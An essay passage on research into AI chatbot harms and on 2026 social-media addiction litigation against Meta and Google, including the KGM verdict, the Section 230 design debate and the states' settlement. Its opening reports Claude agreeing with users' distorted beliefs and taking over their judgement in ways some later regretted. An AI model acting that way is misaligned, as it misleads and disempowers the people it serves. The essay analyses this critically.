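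Anthropic summarises this as a gap between how users see these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards, but nobody rated the same conversation twice. The researchers compared two different sets of conversations, and they often identified the second set by signs of regret, such as a user who had sent a message Claude drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". People who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The result shows that some users came to regret following Claude's advice, but not what share of those who were pleased at first later changed their minds. Asking a random sample of users to rate their conversations again after a month would measure that share.

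The ratings for distorted beliefs are more worrying for OpenAI's plan. A man who now believes that his colleagues are spying on him, because Claude agreed with him, doesn't think he got bad advice and would probably still give it a thumbs-up a month later. Later ratings can reveal mistakes that people discover, such as a message that ended a friendship, but they can't reveal false beliefs that people still hold.

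People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and conversations that stand out are more likely to be rated. Risky conversations became more common in this sample during 2025, but the researchers can't say why. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or complaints about simple errors may have become rarer as the model improved, which would raise the share of other conversations, including risky ones.

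Sharma and colleagues then tested whether Anthropic's training would encourage such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite it, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used one of the company's reward models to select the best answer. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgement changed little when there were more answers to choose from. Users' own ratings had clearly favoured this behaviour, but selection with the reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither encouraged nor reduced it much. The prompts were artificial, so the test can't show how often the issue comes up in training.

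### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts decide whether a company wronged a particular person, which is a narrower question than researchers ask. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had wronged a 20-year-old woman identified as KGM in court papers and as Kaley by her lawyers. AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that she told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

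Her lawyers had to prove that the companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, though not necessarily the only or main cause. They argued that the companies had designed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications to hook young users. The jurors agreed by 10–2 votes; a civil verdict in California requires nine of twelve. They found the companies negligent both in designing Instagram and YouTube and in failing to warn users of the risks, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*.

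The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and another $3 million to punish the companies. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one juror as saying of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it." Meta's share of the $6 million was 70%, or $4.2 million.

Meta argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes. It pointed to a turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is a video service more like television than social media, and that she had used it less as she grew older. By its figures, she had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the part of the service with an endless feed. That is strong evidence against blaming Shorts, but it doesn't cover autoplay or notifications elsewhere on YouTube. Both companies also said they offer tools for limiting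 use, but Meta's research on settings gives some reason to doubt that a nine-year-old would find and use them.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was mainly about failing to protect children from predators and misleading the public about safety, so it provides little evidence about compulsive use.

### Whether design can be separated from content

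The Los Angeles case could go ahead only because it was about design. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court therefore told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw.

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that a platform's design can't be separated from its content. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same endless feed, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, in which every video shows paint drying. He says nobody would be addicted to it. In his view, any harm the features do comes from the content they deliver, so a lawsuit about the features is really about the content. He fears that plaintiffs will also sue small forums and search engines over their design, since every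 site has to decide how to arrange what its users post.

The law professor Eric Goldman makes this argument in legal terms. He regards the line between design and content as illusory, because a social media service consists of other people's posts and decisions about how to present them are a publisher's decisions. In *Comments on the Jury Verdict* (2026), published on his blog, he warns that liability on this scale endangers the whole industry. Calvert (2026), in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, objects that the verdict depends on the jury's finding that the content wasn't what harmed K.G.M.

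Masnick's example shows that design needs content to have an effect, but not that design makes no difference. A test would keep the content fixed and change the design. If the man in bed sleeps more when the same videos come in a feed that stops after 20 minutes, the endless feed was reducing his sleep. The design can be blamed for that even though it would have had no effect without the videos.

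His argument is stronger for some features than for others. A notification at two in the morning can wake a child whatever it says, and a feed can be set to end after 20 minutes whatever posts it contains. A recommender is different because it chooses which post comes next. The kind of harm matters too. Almost any gripping video can keep someone awake, but Kaley's injuries included body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with how one looks, and it is hard to see how a feed of chess problems could have contributed to that. Nobody could test how she would have fared with the same posts and a different feed, and the published trials haven't isolated individual features, so the jury had no experiment to rely on.

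The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected the companies' version of the argument on 9 June, when she refused their requests for a new trial. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley independently of the content. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta maintains that Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech protect it, and a higher court could overturn the verdict on those grounds without deciding whether the apps harmed Kaley.

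### One plaintiff and the average user

The verdict came in a *bellwether* case, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar cases are worth. In June, more than 3,300 such cases were pending in California's state courts and about 2,400 in federal court. The verdict may influence all of them, but it is not a measure of the apps' average harm.

Kaley's case was drawn at random, but only from people who had sued, and people sue when something has gone badly wrong. Suppose an app seriously harms 1,000 of its million young users and slightly improves life for the other 999,000. The average effect could well be positive, but each of the 1,000 might have a good case. Suppose instead that the app makes every user lose ten minutes' sleep a night. The total harm could be much larger, but no single user would have an injury worth taking to court.

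The jury decided only whether negligence was more likely than not to have been a substantial factor in her injuries, whereas a researcher would try to estimate how much better off she would have been without the apps. The size of the award doesn't measure the harm either, because half of it was meant to punish.

For the same reasons, the small average effects in company experiments don't contradict the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues mention diet videos, which are fine for most people but could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder who sees many of them. A company can look for such groups, and YouTube has described a change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most unhealthy content. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people reported an average, in which harm to a girl like Kaley would barely show.

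### What the documents say about knowledge and measurement

The exhibits are better evidence about the companies than about their users. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes two internal Meta documents that Kaley's lawyers showed the jury. One reportedly said that to win big with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". The other showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

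These documents suggest that the company knew it had users below its own minimum age and measured how often they came back, and that someone there saw attracting children as a way to grow. They don't show that the 11-year-olds wanted to stop and couldn't, because children would also return often to a product they loved. The lawyers chose the exhibits to win a case, so the jury would have seen few of the dull or reassuring documents that any large company produces.

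Other Meta documents show that the company asked users about their experience as well as measuring engagement. It ran a continuing survey on how many people had recently encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation, and its large tests included questions about satisfaction and well-being. The more important question is which measurements decided whether a change went ahead.

A 2020 document says that measures of users' sentiment are "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Suppose a change makes people spend 1% more time in the app and leaves them slightly less satisfied. A two-week test can detect the extra time clearly, but it can't distinguish the fall in satisfaction from random differences between users. If the team launches whatever shows a clear gain, it will launch this change and many others like it, without anyone deciding that satisfaction doesn't matter.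 The company would then profit from an imprecise measure of well-being without falsifying it.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, gave a harsher account. He testified in August 2026 that the company consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. The AP report *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying of Meta that if people step away from the product, "they are not going to make any money". Béjar was in a position to know how decisions were made, though he is a long-standing critic of the company. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety when he began his own testimony.

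### The states' settlement with Meta

Béjar and Mosseri were witnesses in a federal trial in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial lasted little more than a week. On 26 August the states' attorneys general announced that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. The deal came before Zuckerberg was due to testify and before the jury reached a verdict, so the states' accusations remain undecided.

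The sum is about 8% of Meta's revenue for 2025, or roughly a month's income. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought very unlikely. Under the proposed settlement, it would also change Facebook and Instagram for children:

- a hard cap on daily use, with pauses
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- stronger age checks and parental controls
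- limits on features that invite comparison, such as like counts
- controls on bullying and on material about eating disorders and self-harm

Most of these changes concern design, and the last concerns content, so the settlement avoids having to separate the two.

Earlier evidence suggests that some of the terms will do more than others. When Instagram studied hiding like counts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, and general well-being didn't change. A hard cap looks more promising, since daily limits reduced use in the experiment with adult Android users. But those adults chose their own limits, and a 14-year-old who reaches a cap set by someone else may either put the phone down or switch to another app, such as TikTok.
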